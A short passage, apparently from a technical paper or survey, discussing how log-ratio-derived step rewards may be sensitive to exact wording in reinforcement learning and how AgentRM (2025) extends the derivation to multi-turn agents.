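Step rewards probably also depend on exact wording, as the log-ratio does, which could cause problems in reinforcement learning because the policy's wording keeps changing. *AgentRM* (2025) applies the same derivation to agents that act over many turns, with a squared-error loss on how much of the task they completed. The tokens in that setting describe actions, which may vary less in wording than free text does.
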